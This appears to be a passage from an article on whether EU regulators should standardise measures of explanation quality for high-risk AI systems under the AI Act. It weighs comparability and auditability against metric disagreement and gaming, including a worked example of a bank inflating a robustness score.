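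Harmonised European standards are meant to give suppliers a technical way to comply with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but they are late. In July 2026, the European Union's amendment to the Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), named the delay as one reason compliance had been a heavier burden than expected. Without a standard that covers explanations, a supplier has no agreed test of whether a system is "sufficiently transparent".

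| Text | Measure of explanation quality | Threshold | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Score | Robustness and fidelity | None | None, only random noise |
| Medical-imaging protocol | Three measures of robustness | None | Altered images |
| NIST's four principles | Surveys many, requires none | None | Describes several, requires no test |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (draft) | Defines behavioural accuracy without a formula | None in the definition | Annex on security and privacy concerns |
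| AI Act, Article 13 | None | "Sufficiently transparent" | None on explanations |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | "Clear and meaningful" | None |

### Should regulators standardise now?

One argument for a common standard is that it would make results comparable. Both proposals use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but a buyer can't tell from LIME's 0.70 on the Malagasy data and SmoothGrad's 0.78 on skin images which method is more robust, because the data, the disturbance and the treatment of the scores all differ.

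A common protocol would also help auditors. Seth and Sankarapu argue that any explanation is currently acceptable because auditors have no agreed measure for rejecting one. They warn that explanations could become a formality for regulators. Fixed settings would prevent evaluators from searching for the combination that makes their preferred method win. If Article 13 takes effect without a common test, each supplier will choose its own test.

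The main argument against requiring a particular measure by regulation is that the measures still disagree. For compressed skin images, a regulator who adopted structural similarity would favour GradCAM++, while one who adopted distance would favour SmoothGrad. A regulation that copied the Trust Score's fidelity formula would have rewarded explanations that miss the important features. Such a mistake may last for years, because regulations take longer to correct than papers.

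Fixed targets also encourage gaming. Suppose a regulator requires a robustness of at least 0.90, and a bank's explanations reach only 0.72 because a little noise changes the shares for debts and postcode from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.20 and 0.80. The bank could average every explanation with a fixed one that gives both features 0.50. The shares would then change from 0.65 and 0.35 to 0.35 and 0.65, raising the robustness to 0.93. The bank would pass, although the main reason would still switch from debts to postcode. A separate minimum for faithfulness would limit this trick, but a bank well above that minimum could lose some faithfulness and still pass.

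Seth and Sankarapu discuss the objection that medicine and finance need different measures. As a compromise, they propose a common core of measures for properties such as fidelity and robustness, with additional measures for each sector. The hardest disagreement remains within the core, because infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same decision. Seth and Sankarapu also want measures that nobody can manipulate by changing the settings. No measure in either proposal meets that standard, since even the Trust Score depends on the amount of noise, the numbers of features removed and the two weights.

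These objections apply mainly to setting thresholds and choosing a single measure. Regulators could already standardise other parts of the procedure, such as publishing every setting, reporting each measure separately and, as a control, scoring explanations known to be worthless. This control would probably have exposed the backwards fidelity formula. Removing three random features out of 83 seldom changes a prediction much, so random explanations would have scored close to 1, above SHAP on every model in the audit.
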